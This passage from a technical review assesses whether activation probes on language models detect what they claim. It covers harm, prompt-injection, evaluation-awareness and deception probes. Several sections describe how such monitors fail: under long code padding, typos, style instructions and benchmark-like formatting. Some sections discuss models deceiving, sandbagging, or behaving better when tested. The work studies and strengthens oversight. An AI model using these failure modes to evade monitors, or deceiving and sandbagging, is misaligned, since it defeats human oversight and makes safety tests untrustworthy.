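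A simpler signal held up better than the activation probe when the subjects were new. Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its top candidates for the first token. On ParaRel, this average scored 0.692 with familiar subjects, far below the probe's 0.888, but 0.731 with new subjects, slightly above the probe's 0.703.

Comparing two answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. Kirin did this with a second set of 1,164 logic puzzles. Across puzzles, the activations (AUROC 0.683) did no better than the model's token confidence combined with six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof (0.681). Adding the activations to those features raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. But when the model had answered the same puzzle once correctly and once incorrectly,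 the probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 test pairs. The words can explain this result, because a TF-IDF classifier on the same 48 tokens reached 75%.

### PARALLAX and its text-similarity criterion

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, applied a text baseline on a much larger scale, to 22 ways of detecting hallucinations on six datasets. Four of the datasets put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. In the other two, the model wrote its own response and someone, or another model, judged it afterwards. Their baseline, TxtEmb, is the cosine similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of two texts:

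s = cos(tfidf(hallucinated answer), tfidf(reference answer))

They flag a detector on a dataset if its AUROC is within 0.05 of TxtEmb's. This margin is about twice the average half-width of their confidence intervals, which was 0.024. They say a flagged detector's score comes from differences in the text, not from detecting real uncertainty in the model.

On the HaluEval dataset, TxtEmb scored 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, which reads the differences between activations at four of the upper layers, scored 0.96 with Llama-3.3-70B. When the model wrote its own responses to the same dataset, DRIFT's score fell to 0.62. On HaluBench, where the model also answers freely, DRIFT and an older linear probe called SAPLMA both scored 0.91. TxtEmb scored 0.77 there in the paper's main results, 0.14 lower, though the paper's overview gives TxtEmb a score near 0.50 on datasets where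 the model answers freely.

The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is good evidence that the original score overstated what DRIFT could do in practice. The cause of the fall is unclear, because the new responses contained Llama's own mistakes instead of wrong answers written by ChatGPT, and Llama's mistakes may be harder to detect for other reasons.

The printed formula for TxtEmb gives the same value whichever of the two answers the detector is judging, so it could not rank one above the other. The experiment presumably compared the answer under test with the reference. If so, the baseline was given the correct answer, labelled as correct, which is an advantage over an ordinary text classifier. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also apply the criterion unevenly. On TruthfulQA, DRIFT's 0.73 is only 0.04 above TxtEmb's 0.69, yet they treat the gap as confirmation of a real internal signal.

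### Equal scores can come from different cues

The more serious difficulty is that similar scores don't show that two detectors use similar cues. Two detectors can each be right 90% of the time and make their mistakes on different examples. PARALLAX shows that a probe need not pick up an available text cue. On HaluEval, SAPLMA scored 0.54, close to chance, even though TxtEmb reached 0.98. A strong text baseline means only that a probe could have succeeded through the text. Testing whether it did requires comparing the two detectors on examples where the cues point to different labels.

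In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from the end of a question to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. They used either that model's own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. The three models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage over the best alternative. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had reached a similar result by fine-tuning whole models. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B predicted its own.

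But the models in Ashuach and colleagues' experiment succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that Gemma will succeed is usually a sign that Llama will too. When the researchers scored the same probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed, the probe on a model's own activations led the probe on the other model's by about 5% on factual questions. There was still no lead in mathematics. The probes were therefore reading different information on factual questions, which the results on the full test sets did not show. The 5% lead does not carry over to ordinary questions, because on the selected questions any sign that the other model will succeed is a sign that the first will fail, which penalises the probe on the other model.

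### Beating the baseline does not establish use

If a probe clearly beats every text baseline tried so far, the activations make accessible some information that those baselines missed, but the model may still not use that information when it answers. *Grounding Probes* (2026) is an extreme case, since it detects hallucinations by running the text through a separate observer model. The model that wrote the answer cannot have used the observer's activations, however well the probe performs.

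The gap can also arise within one model. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one linear probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The second probe was often more than 90% accurate, and the two probes frequently predicted different options. So in some cases the correct answer was decodable even though the model gave a wrong one. The model might still have used that information to some extent, for instance by making the correct option more likely without ranking it first.

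Kirin tried to improve the model's answers by pushing its activations along directions taken from probes, and by giving it extra passes through its layers on questions that his probe marked as hard. None of these attempts worked. As with a failed patch, the model could still be using the probe's signal, and Kirin makes no claim either way.

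## Running an unchanged probe on altered inputs

A text-only baseline identifies cues that a probe could have used. To find out which cues it did use, an experimenter can train the probe on unmodified inputs, confirm that it works on new inputs of the same kind, freeze it, and then score it on activations from altered inputs.

Freezing applies to everything the experimenter fitted: the weights, the constant b, the threshold and any rescaling of the activations. Many probes first subtract the average training activation. If someone recomputes that average on the altered inputs, the subtraction cancels any shift that all their activations share, such as the vector d in the formatting example. The test would then miss a failure that users of the original probe would run into. Training a new probe on the altered inputs would instead test whether the fact can still be decoded from their activations.

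### What each result allows one to infer

A stable score means different things depending on the edit. If the edit preserved the fact, as a change of style does, the probe is robust to that change. If the edit removed the fact and the probe still recovers the original label, the probe has another source for the answer. If the edit replaced the fact and the probe outputs the new value, its output depends on the edited words or on something that changed with them.

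A drop towards chance can mean that the probe lost the information it relied on, that its scores moved past the threshold, or that the unfamiliar input weakened the signal. AUROC and a matching nuisance edit help distinguish these explanations.

A reversal, meaning accuracy far below chance, is more informative than a drop. On a balanced test set, a probe with no information scores about 50% wherever its threshold lies. A probe that scores 10% must still be detecting something that now accompanies the wrong label. In the constructed example, swapping the colours produced a reversal in the probe that read the kitchen-or-garage cue.

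This reasoning only works if the test set contains both labels. Many safety datasets contain only harmful prompts or only harmless ones, and a probe that classifies every prompt as harmless scores 0% on the harmful sets and 100% on the harmless sets. A score of 0% on harmful prompts may therefore reflect a misplaced threshold rather than a reversal.

### Harm probes on unfamiliar datasets

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the test on probes trained to detect malicious prompts. They used seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and took the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. The probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that fits the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. Each training set combined one harmless and one malicious dataset, with at most 500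 prompts from each.

Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, and one of two malicious datasets, and applied them unchanged to three datasets not used in training. Across the 14 probes, accuracy was between 0.4% and 43.4% on the malicious prompts in AdvBench and between 0.0% and 30.5% on those in HarmBench, so the probes misclassified most of these prompts as harmless. On Dolly, which is harmless, accuracy was between 79.2% and 95.2%.

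A better threshold would probably have recovered some of this, but not all. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts and 10.2% of the Dolly prompts. Those Dolly prompts therefore scored higher than every HarmBench prompt, so the AUROC between the two datasets was at most 0.90. It could have been much lower, but accuracy at a single threshold isn't enough to tell.

Changing the layer didn't help much. Probes on the first layer of three models reached 94.2% to 97.9% on familiar datasets and 23.3% to 32.5% on AdvBench. The network has done very little processing by that point, so the high scores on familiar data suggest that simple cues are enough to tell the training datasets apart.

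A text-only baseline supports the same interpretation. Wang and colleagues trained Naive Bayes classifiers, which combine evidence from how often each word or short word sequence occurs in each class. On familiar datasets, these classifiers scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. As with PARALLAX, these scores don't show that the probes relied on the same cues. The researchers didn't test Naive Bayes on the unfamiliar prompts where the probes failed, so it is unclear whether it would fail there too.

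### Removing the harm and keeping the sentence

Wang and colleagues directly tested whether the probes depended on wording by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocuous while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original malicious prompts and a harmless dataset, then applied them to the cleaned prompts.

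Probe accuracy fell from around 99% to between 8.0% and 37.0% on the cleaned prompts, depending on the model and datasets. For the Gemma-3-4B probe trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, it fell from 99.0% to 24.4%. How to interpret that drop depends on how the cleaned prompts were labeled. If they were labeled harmless, the probe still flagged 75.6% of them after the harmful content was removed. If they kept their original "malicious" label, the probe flagged only 24.4%, so it mostly responded to the removal as it should.

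The paper is inconsistent on this point. The caption of its results table describes the probes as keeping "high accuracy on cleaned malicious content", while the main text describes a collapse. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour if the caption means that the probes went on answering "malicious" and the text scores that answer as wrong. A later experiment confirms that cleaned prompts count as harmless. In it, GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%, and Wang and colleagues explain the rise by saying that the probes now correctly identified the prompts as benign. Subtracting each accuracy from 100% gives the share of harmless prompts that the probes still flagged:

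| Model and source of the prompts | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B, HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

Neither column contains harmful requests, so the difference between them must come from the wording. This is good evidence that phrasing had a large effect on the probes' outputs. It doesn't rule out an effect of harm, because the experiment covers only three of the four combinations of content and phrasing, leaving out harmful requests in new wording. If the probes flagged those requests, they would be responding to harm as well as phrasing, and if they missed them, phrasing would explain nearly everything.

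The cleaned prompts may also have been odd, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sounded like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A probe might flag such a prompt because it is strange, or because the replacement still resembles the original. Equally strange substitutions in Alpaca prompts would have provided the matching nuisance edit. Some of the cleaned prompts may also have been near-copies of training prompts, which would make the probe more likely to give the same output as before.

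The researchers also tried harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", from the XSTest dataset. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words, but the example also has the "How to" form of many malicious prompts. Running the probes on a question like "How to start a Python process" would help separate the two explanations.

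### Is the probe or the model at fault?

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation, and the cleaned prompts fell close to the malicious ones. They take this to mean that sentence structure shapes the model's representation more than meaning does. But the plot would not show whether harmfulness is easy to read along a direction with little overall variation, which it could be.

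Another explanation is that the model represents harm well enough, but the training data led the probe to rely on something else. Malicious prompts and Alpaca instructions differ in harm, topic, phrasing and origin, and a probe can lower its training loss by using any of these differences. Wang and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they asked three of the models whether a prompt was malicious, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each dataset, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and the probes don't use this understanding. They also call shallow pattern-learning inherent to probing. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because although they varied the layer and the type of classifier, they never trained a probe on harmful and harmless prompts with matching phrasing.

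Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, changed which moments the probes were trained to distinguish. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Their standard probes were trained to distinguish moments when an agent had just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversations. These probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00 in the usual evaluation, but a classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation, such as the position of the current step and the length of the text, reached 0.91 to 0.98.

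The frozen-probe test used "clean twins", the same moments in runs of the same task without an injection. At the usual threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins across six models, in applications included in the training data. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an injection. Yet they ranked a real attack above its twin with a median AUROC of 0.87, so they were detecting part of the injection as well as its surroundings. The false alarms alone would have suggested that the probes ignored the injection. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data, with the classifier otherwise unchanged, cut the share of flagged twins from 59% to 17%. This supports the view that the training contrast caused much of the false-alarm problem.

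More varied training data also helps harm probes, though it doesn't solve the problem. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), who works for the AI security vendor Zenity, trained probes on 16 of 17 datasets and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench prompts when AdvBench was left out, compared with 41.7% for the better of Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model. On HarmBench, Fomin's probe detected only 42.8%, compared with 29.0% for theirs. Its AUROC over all the left-out datasets was 0.912, compared with 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation. For three other models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

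Part of the difficulty may lie in the representation itself. A classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a prompt came from 89.1% of the time. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset, probe performance on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by about 0.02. Some of the directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry information about harm as well, so a probe cannot ignore them without losing some of that information.

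The position where a probe reads activations also matters. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole input, which follows formatting tokens marking the end of the user's turn. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, activations at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the input grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse it.

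Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. A classifier based on this direction correctly labelled 78.5% to 100% of the XSTest prompts that the models had wrongly refused. When they added the direction to the activations for harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, its answer increasingly switched from "No" to "Certainly". Adding a similar direction for refusal mostly didn't change the "No". This suggests that the models represent harm in a way that affects their judgments. But the same classifier caught only 54.6% to 93.9% of the harmful requests that the models had accepted, so it isn't a dependable detector either. The models and the probe also differ from those in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so these results don't directly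 refute their findings.

Wang and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether their models represented harm in the activations that the probes read. The models judged requests accurately when prompted to, but the probes read activations from the requests alone. A model might work out whether a request is harmful only when asked. Running the same probes on activations from the prompt that asks for a judgment would help to answer this. If the probes then generalised well, adding the question would have caused the improvement.

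### Shifts that remove nothing

An unchanged probe can also fail when the information it should detect is still in the input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Almost all of the 3,175 training prompts were short; 41 were conversations in which the malicious purpose emerged over several turns, and none were long documents. They then tested the probes on harmful requests accompanied by large amounts of source code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The mean-pooled probe missed 99.13% of these attacks, compared with 13.69% of short ones.

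Averaging explains most of this. In an invented prompt of 200 tokens, 100 tokens score +3 and the rest score −1, so the average is +1, above a threshold of 0. If someone adds 899,800 tokens of code that also score −1, the average falls to −0.9996, and the probe misses the attack even though the request and its token scores haven't changed. A prompt containing only code would average −1. A lower threshold could separate the two prompts in this example, but the ordinary variation between real code files would be much larger than 0.0004.

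Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem, because the request still scores +3 in the long prompt. But it also makes false positives more likely, because a harmless prompt of a million tokens has a million chances to contain one token with a high score. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts.

The researchers prefer a compromise that computes a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens, with weights learned in training, and then takes the highest average. A short suspicious passage therefore keeps its score however long the prompt is, while a single stray token counts for less. They also searched for other designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The table gives their results.

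| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% |
| Highest token scores | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 20.85% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% | 32.05% |
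| Learned weights, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% |

The researchers trained the window probe only on the short prompts and a few conversations, and it read activations from the same model as the probe that missed nearly everything. The information must therefore have been in the activations. A frozen probe's failure on long inputs is weak evidence about whether the model registered the request, unless other ways of combining the tokens fail too. However, the researchers chose the window design partly because of these test results, so it may do somewhat worse on new long prompts.

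Adding long prompts to the training data worked slightly better on long attacks but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. It helped little with multi-turn attacks, and every probe in the table still missed at least a fifth of them, possibly because only 41 training examples were of this kind. The task is also hard in itself, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% when prompted to classify the same conversations from their text. Many of these figures have wide error bars, and the study doesn't establish which of the top designs is best.

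Even small changes to the input can matter for a monitor that must keep false alarms rare. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that ordinary typing errors lowered a frozen probe's AUROC only from 0.998 to 0.9925, but cut the share of malicious prompts it caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can barely change even when detection drops sharply at the strict thresholds that monitors use.

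Some frozen probes still work when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a language model has mixed up which facts in its prompt belong together. On six models, the frozen probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did when the prompts had unfamiliar vocabulary, unfamiliar distracting text or a different amount of interfering material. With two of these changes at once, the probe was still better on five of the six. However, it could remain better than the model's confidence even if both became less accurate.

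## Training the probe on mixed input variants

When a frozen probe fails on altered inputs, its training data may have let it rely on a shortcut. To test this, an experimenter can train a new probe of the same kind on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The language model stays the same, so if the new probe works on the altered inputs, the activations contained a better signal than the one the old probe used.

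### The procedure

In the constructed box prompts, the setting is a kitchen in 90% of the red cases and a garage in 90% of the blue ones. To break this link, the experimenter copies every prompt, changes only the setting in the copy, and keeps the label. Across the originals and copies, the setting predicts the colour no better than chance. The experimenter then runs the model on all the prompts and trains one probe on the pooled activations.

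Suppose the activation contains two numbers. One, s, is a noisy record of the key's colour, averaging +1 for red and −1 for blue with a standard deviation of 1. The other, c, is +1 for a kitchen and −1 for a garage. With enough training data, a logistic probe arrives at

score = 2s + ln(p / (1 − p)) · c

where p is the share of training prompts that pair red with a kitchen or blue with a garage. At p = 0.9 the setting gets a weight of 2.2, slightly more than the colour. At p = 0.5 its weight is zero.

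The probe trained on the originals is 93% accurate on new prompts of the same kind, but only 72% accurate when setting and colour are unrelated. The mixed probe is 84% accurate on both. Mixed training lowers accuracy on the original distribution by nine points, so anyone who compared the probes only on that distribution would pick the wrong one. In a real network the two signals may overlap. If s were slightly higher in kitchens, the best mixed probe would give c a small negative weight to correct for it.

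A prompt and its copy should both go in the training data or both in the test data. The experimenter should also keep at least one type of variant out of training, for example by moving some test stories to a ship or rewriting them as chat messages, because new kitchen and garage prompts only test whether the probe can handle variation it has already seen. Mixed training only removes shortcuts that the variants break. If Anna appears in all the red stories, she also appears in their copies, so the probe can still learn to detect Anna instead of red.

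### Probes for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave better during tests, which would make safety tests unreliable. Researchers have looked for it by training probes to distinguish benchmark questions from users' chats. But benchmark questions often have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, and a probe could succeed by detecting the layout.

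Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format with a two-by-two design. The context is either evaluation or deployment (ordinary use), and the format is either benchmark or casual. The hardest cell to fill was deployment context in benchmark format, so the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats, as benchmark questions. Devbunova also matched the lengths of the ordinary ShareGPT messages to those of the benchmark questions, because the raw messages had a median of 113 characters and the questions had 248.

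The probes read the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The single-contrast probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT messages, which is the usual method, while the paired probe was trained on all four groups. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Prompts | Context | Format | Single-contrast probe | Paired probe |
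|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, ARC and GSM8K questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages, reformatted | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Within each format, the single-contrast probe's decisions hardly depended on context. It labelled 94.5% of reformatted deployment prompts "evaluation", and paired training cut this to 7.2%. Results were similar at other layers. When DeepSeek made the messages sound academic without changing their layout, the single-contrast probe labelled almost none of them "evaluation", so it responded to layout rather than formality.

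DeepSeek had filled in an answer in some of the rewrites. Before Devbunova removed these answers, the single-contrast probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites "evaluation". Devbunova reports only decisions at a threshold, so the probe may still have ranked real tests above reformatted chats, much as Kale and Vishwanath's probes ranked real attacks above their clean counterparts.

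It is less clear what the paired probe learned. Every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt did, so whether a prompt came from ShareGPT predicts its label as well as context does. The first line of a MuTual dialogue comes from a conversation between other speakers, so it is easy to distinguish from a request to an assistant. The reformatted messages still cover subjects that ShareGPT users ask about, and they share DeepSeek's wording. Fomin's work on harm probes showed that activations can predict a prompt's dataset quite reliably. Devbunova's random 80/20 split doesn't test for this problem, because the training and test prompts come from the same sources. It can also put a message in the training set and its rewrite in the test set.

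Another of Devbunova's results makes the problem look serious. The paired probe labelled none of the prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench "evaluation", although both are collections for testing models. Devbunova concludes that such probes are unsuitable as general safety monitors. This was also a test on unfamiliar sources, and a probe that had learned to recognise evaluations should arguably have flagged some of these prompts. A lone harmful request could come from a tester or a user, but that ambiguity doesn't readily explain the result, because a lone line of dialogue is just as ambiguous and the probe flagged every one from MuTual.

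Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* to test whether models could classify the prompts themselves. The best open model reached an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova probed, scored 0.491, no better than chance. Nayan and colleagues nevertheless describe paired training as recovering "a genuine context signal". A model might represent context without being able to report it, but a probe that had only learned to recognise ShareGPT would produce the same results.

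A stronger test would keep whole sources out of training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) came closer to this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, telling the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the direction to separate user chats from MASK, an honesty benchmark they had not used to find it. On each of six models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, but at several layers it fell below chance. Picking the best layer by its test score inflates the result, and MASK prompts differ from chats in more than their purpose.

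### Deception probes and writing style

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested mixed training on types of variant that were absent from the probe's training data. Four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions twice, first under instructions to answer honestly and then under instructions to give deliberately false answers. These instructions were in the system prompt, which precedes the conversation. At the best layer, a linear probe on the last token of the answer distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model.

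Kumar then added a style instruction, such as answering like a pirate, to both system prompts and applied the frozen probes. The average AUROC over eight styles was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for the 4B, 0.609 for the 12B and 0.485 for the 27B. Kumar argues that the probes had relied on small stylistic differences between honest and false answers, and that larger models follow style instructions faithfully enough to overwrite those differences.

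Kumar trained new probes on the plain answers plus answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic), and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B. Kumar concludes that narrow training data entirely explains why the larger models' probes seemed more fragile.

The detailed results support a weaker conclusion. The second experiment also included a probe trained only on plain answers, and it did much better than its counterpart in the first experiment:

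| Unseen style | 4B, plain, first experiment | 4B, plain, second | 4B, mixed | 27B, plain, first experiment | 27B, plain, second | 27B, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.675 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.823 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
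| Average | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

For the 27B model, Kumar moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34 between the experiments. At layer 34, the plain probe already averaged 0.921, and mixed training added only 0.062. So about seven eighths of the apparent recovery from 0.485 did not depend on training the probe on varied styles. The gap between the two model sizes had also disappeared before mixed training. Varied data may still have contributed to these improvements, because Kumar re-selected the layer during the mixed-training experiment. The change of layer doesn't explain why the 4B model's plain probe scored 0.675 on childlike answers in one experiment and 0.998 in the other.

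Even the mixed probe may not detect deception. Every "deceptive" example, in every style, had a system prompt asking for a false answer, so varying the style cannot separate deception from the instruction to deceive. The models often failed to lie, and 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive contained the correct answer. On the 4B and 27B models, the plain probe's AUROC was between 0.998 and 1.000 both for these failures and for successful lies. Kumar thinks this suggests that the probe detects the type of prompt, though it might instead detect an intention to deceive. String matching separated the failures from the successful lies only crudely. For example, one answer that correctly named World War II counted as a lie because it didn't contain "WWII".

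Kumar's text-only baseline, a TF-IDF classifier, performed close to chance. Its input cannot have included the system prompts, because the honest and deceptive prompts are worded differently and a classifier based on word frequencies would have separated them perfectly. The model's input did include them, so the comparison was unfair to the baseline.

A better set of variants would include failed lies labelled as honest answers, or lies that nobody asked for. Kumar's mixed-training experiment also didn't cover other kinds of deception. Without mixed training, the 27B probe scored an AUROC of 0.147 on a dataset of answers that contradict the model's own beliefs, a clear reversal.

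### Limiting what the probe can read

Mixed training requires variants that break the shortcut, and sometimes nobody knows what the shortcut is. Another approach leaves the training data alone and restricts the probe to part of the activation. The usual tool is principal component analysis. If the columns of a matrix U are the chosen components, the probe receives Uᵀh instead of h. In terms of the full activation, its weight vector is then

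w = Uv

where v contains the weights it learns. The probe cannot use any shortcut that lies wholly outside the chosen subspace.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes deceived, then tested them on other kinds of deception. An unrestricted probe reached an AUROC of 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test).

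The researchers then searched the top 100 components for the subset that transferred best. A probe restricted to about 15 components reached 0.929 on the insider-trading reports, and one with about 14 reached 0.832 on sandbagging. The probes learned their weights only from the role-playing data, but the search used labels from the target datasets to choose the components. The scores are therefore an upper bound on what a selection rule could achieve without those labels. They also show that the role-playing data was enough to train a good probe once the right components were known. The components that an ordinary probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activation.

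To choose components without target labels, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the training examples at the two extremes of each component. The model described the contrast and rated how well it should generalise. A probe on the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap to the upper bound. It scored 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25% of the gap. A third target was too easy to show differences between the methods.

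Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built their subspace from separate data. They asked Llama 3.2-3B to answer as different characters, including a spin doctor and a cover-up operator on one side and a whistleblower and a fact-checker on the other. They averaged each character's activations into one vector, then used the main components of these vectors to form the subspace. They built a similar subspace for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear.

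The researchers trained the probes on a few numbers per answer instead of the full activation. Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, this improved transfer for most pairs of training and test datasets, especially where the ordinary probe did badly. Some probes did worse on new examples from their own training dataset. The researchers also compared their method with random subspaces and with components from the training dataset. Several test sets were small (one had only 22 examples), so individual gains may be noise.

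Choosing a subspace means guessing where the useful signal lies, whereas choosing variants means guessing which shortcuts the probe might otherwise learn. Variants are easier to check than descriptions of components, because people can read them and confirm that the label still holds. Yoo and Skapars did not intervene on their components to test whether they played the part the descriptions suggested. The two methods can be combined by choosing a subspace and then training on mixed variants within it.

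Sometimes moving the readout to another token works better than either method. David and colleagues found that training on prompts with typing errors reduced the loss in detection from 12.0 points to 3.7. Appending a short fixed text to the user's message and reading the activation there reduced it to 0.6. A typo changes the activation sharply at its own token, but the effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Moving the readout helps with errors near the end of a message, where the probe normally reads, but it would probably help less with a change of style that affects every sentence.

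### Training the model on altered inputs

All these methods leave the network unchanged. Other methods train the network itself on altered inputs, so that such inputs are no longer outside its training distribution.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. It evaluates methods that rank pixels by their importance to an image classifier. The experimenter replaces the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test images with the average colour, trains a new classifier from scratch, and measures its accuracy. If the ranking was good, accuracy should fall sharply.

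A classifier trained on normal images got 76.68% of ImageNet test images right. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but new classifiers trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So most of the original classifier's drop came from the unfamiliar inputs, since the remaining tenth of the pixels still contained enough information to classify most images.

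But the retrained classifier is a different network and may rely on pixels that the original ignored, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss redundancy. In the box example, if the prompt stated the key's colour twice and the original model read only the first statement, a model retrained without that statement could learn to read the second and score perfectly. This would wrongly suggest that the original model had not used the first. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed that ROAR scores can also mislead because processing an importance map in ways that cannot add information about the classifier often improves its score. The paper traced this to a bias towards blurry maps.

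Hase and colleagues proposed Counterfactual Training, which trains the model on both intact and damaged inputs. Each text appears twice in its training batch, once whole and once with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random, with the same label both times. On average over six datasets, accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points. Accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of removal method made almost no difference.

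Counterfactual Training also changed the explanations. An explanation can be measured by how far the model's confidence falls when the tokens marked as important are removed. With the same search procedure, this drop was up to 24 points smaller on models with Counterfactual Training than on ordinary ones. Hase and colleagues regard the lower figures as more meaningful because they depend less on how a model reacts to inputs it never saw in training. This is a good reason to use the method when building a new model. It is less useful for explaining an existing model, since the results describe the newly trained model that replaces it.

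Training a probe on mixed input variants avoids this problem because the activations still come from the original model. But it replaces the original probe, so it cannot show how that probe worked.

### What the model uses is a separate question

In the numerical example, the original probe gave the setting a weight of 2.2 and the mixed probe gave it zero. The mixed probe's success shows that the colour can be decoded without the setting, but not what weights the original probe used. In Devbunova's experiment, the 94.5% is the usual probe's result, and the 7.2% reflects what another probe could extract from the same activations.

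The mixed probe also doesn't show that the model uses the colour. Training on a more thorough set of variants would make the readout more reliable without making the colour more relevant to the model's choice.

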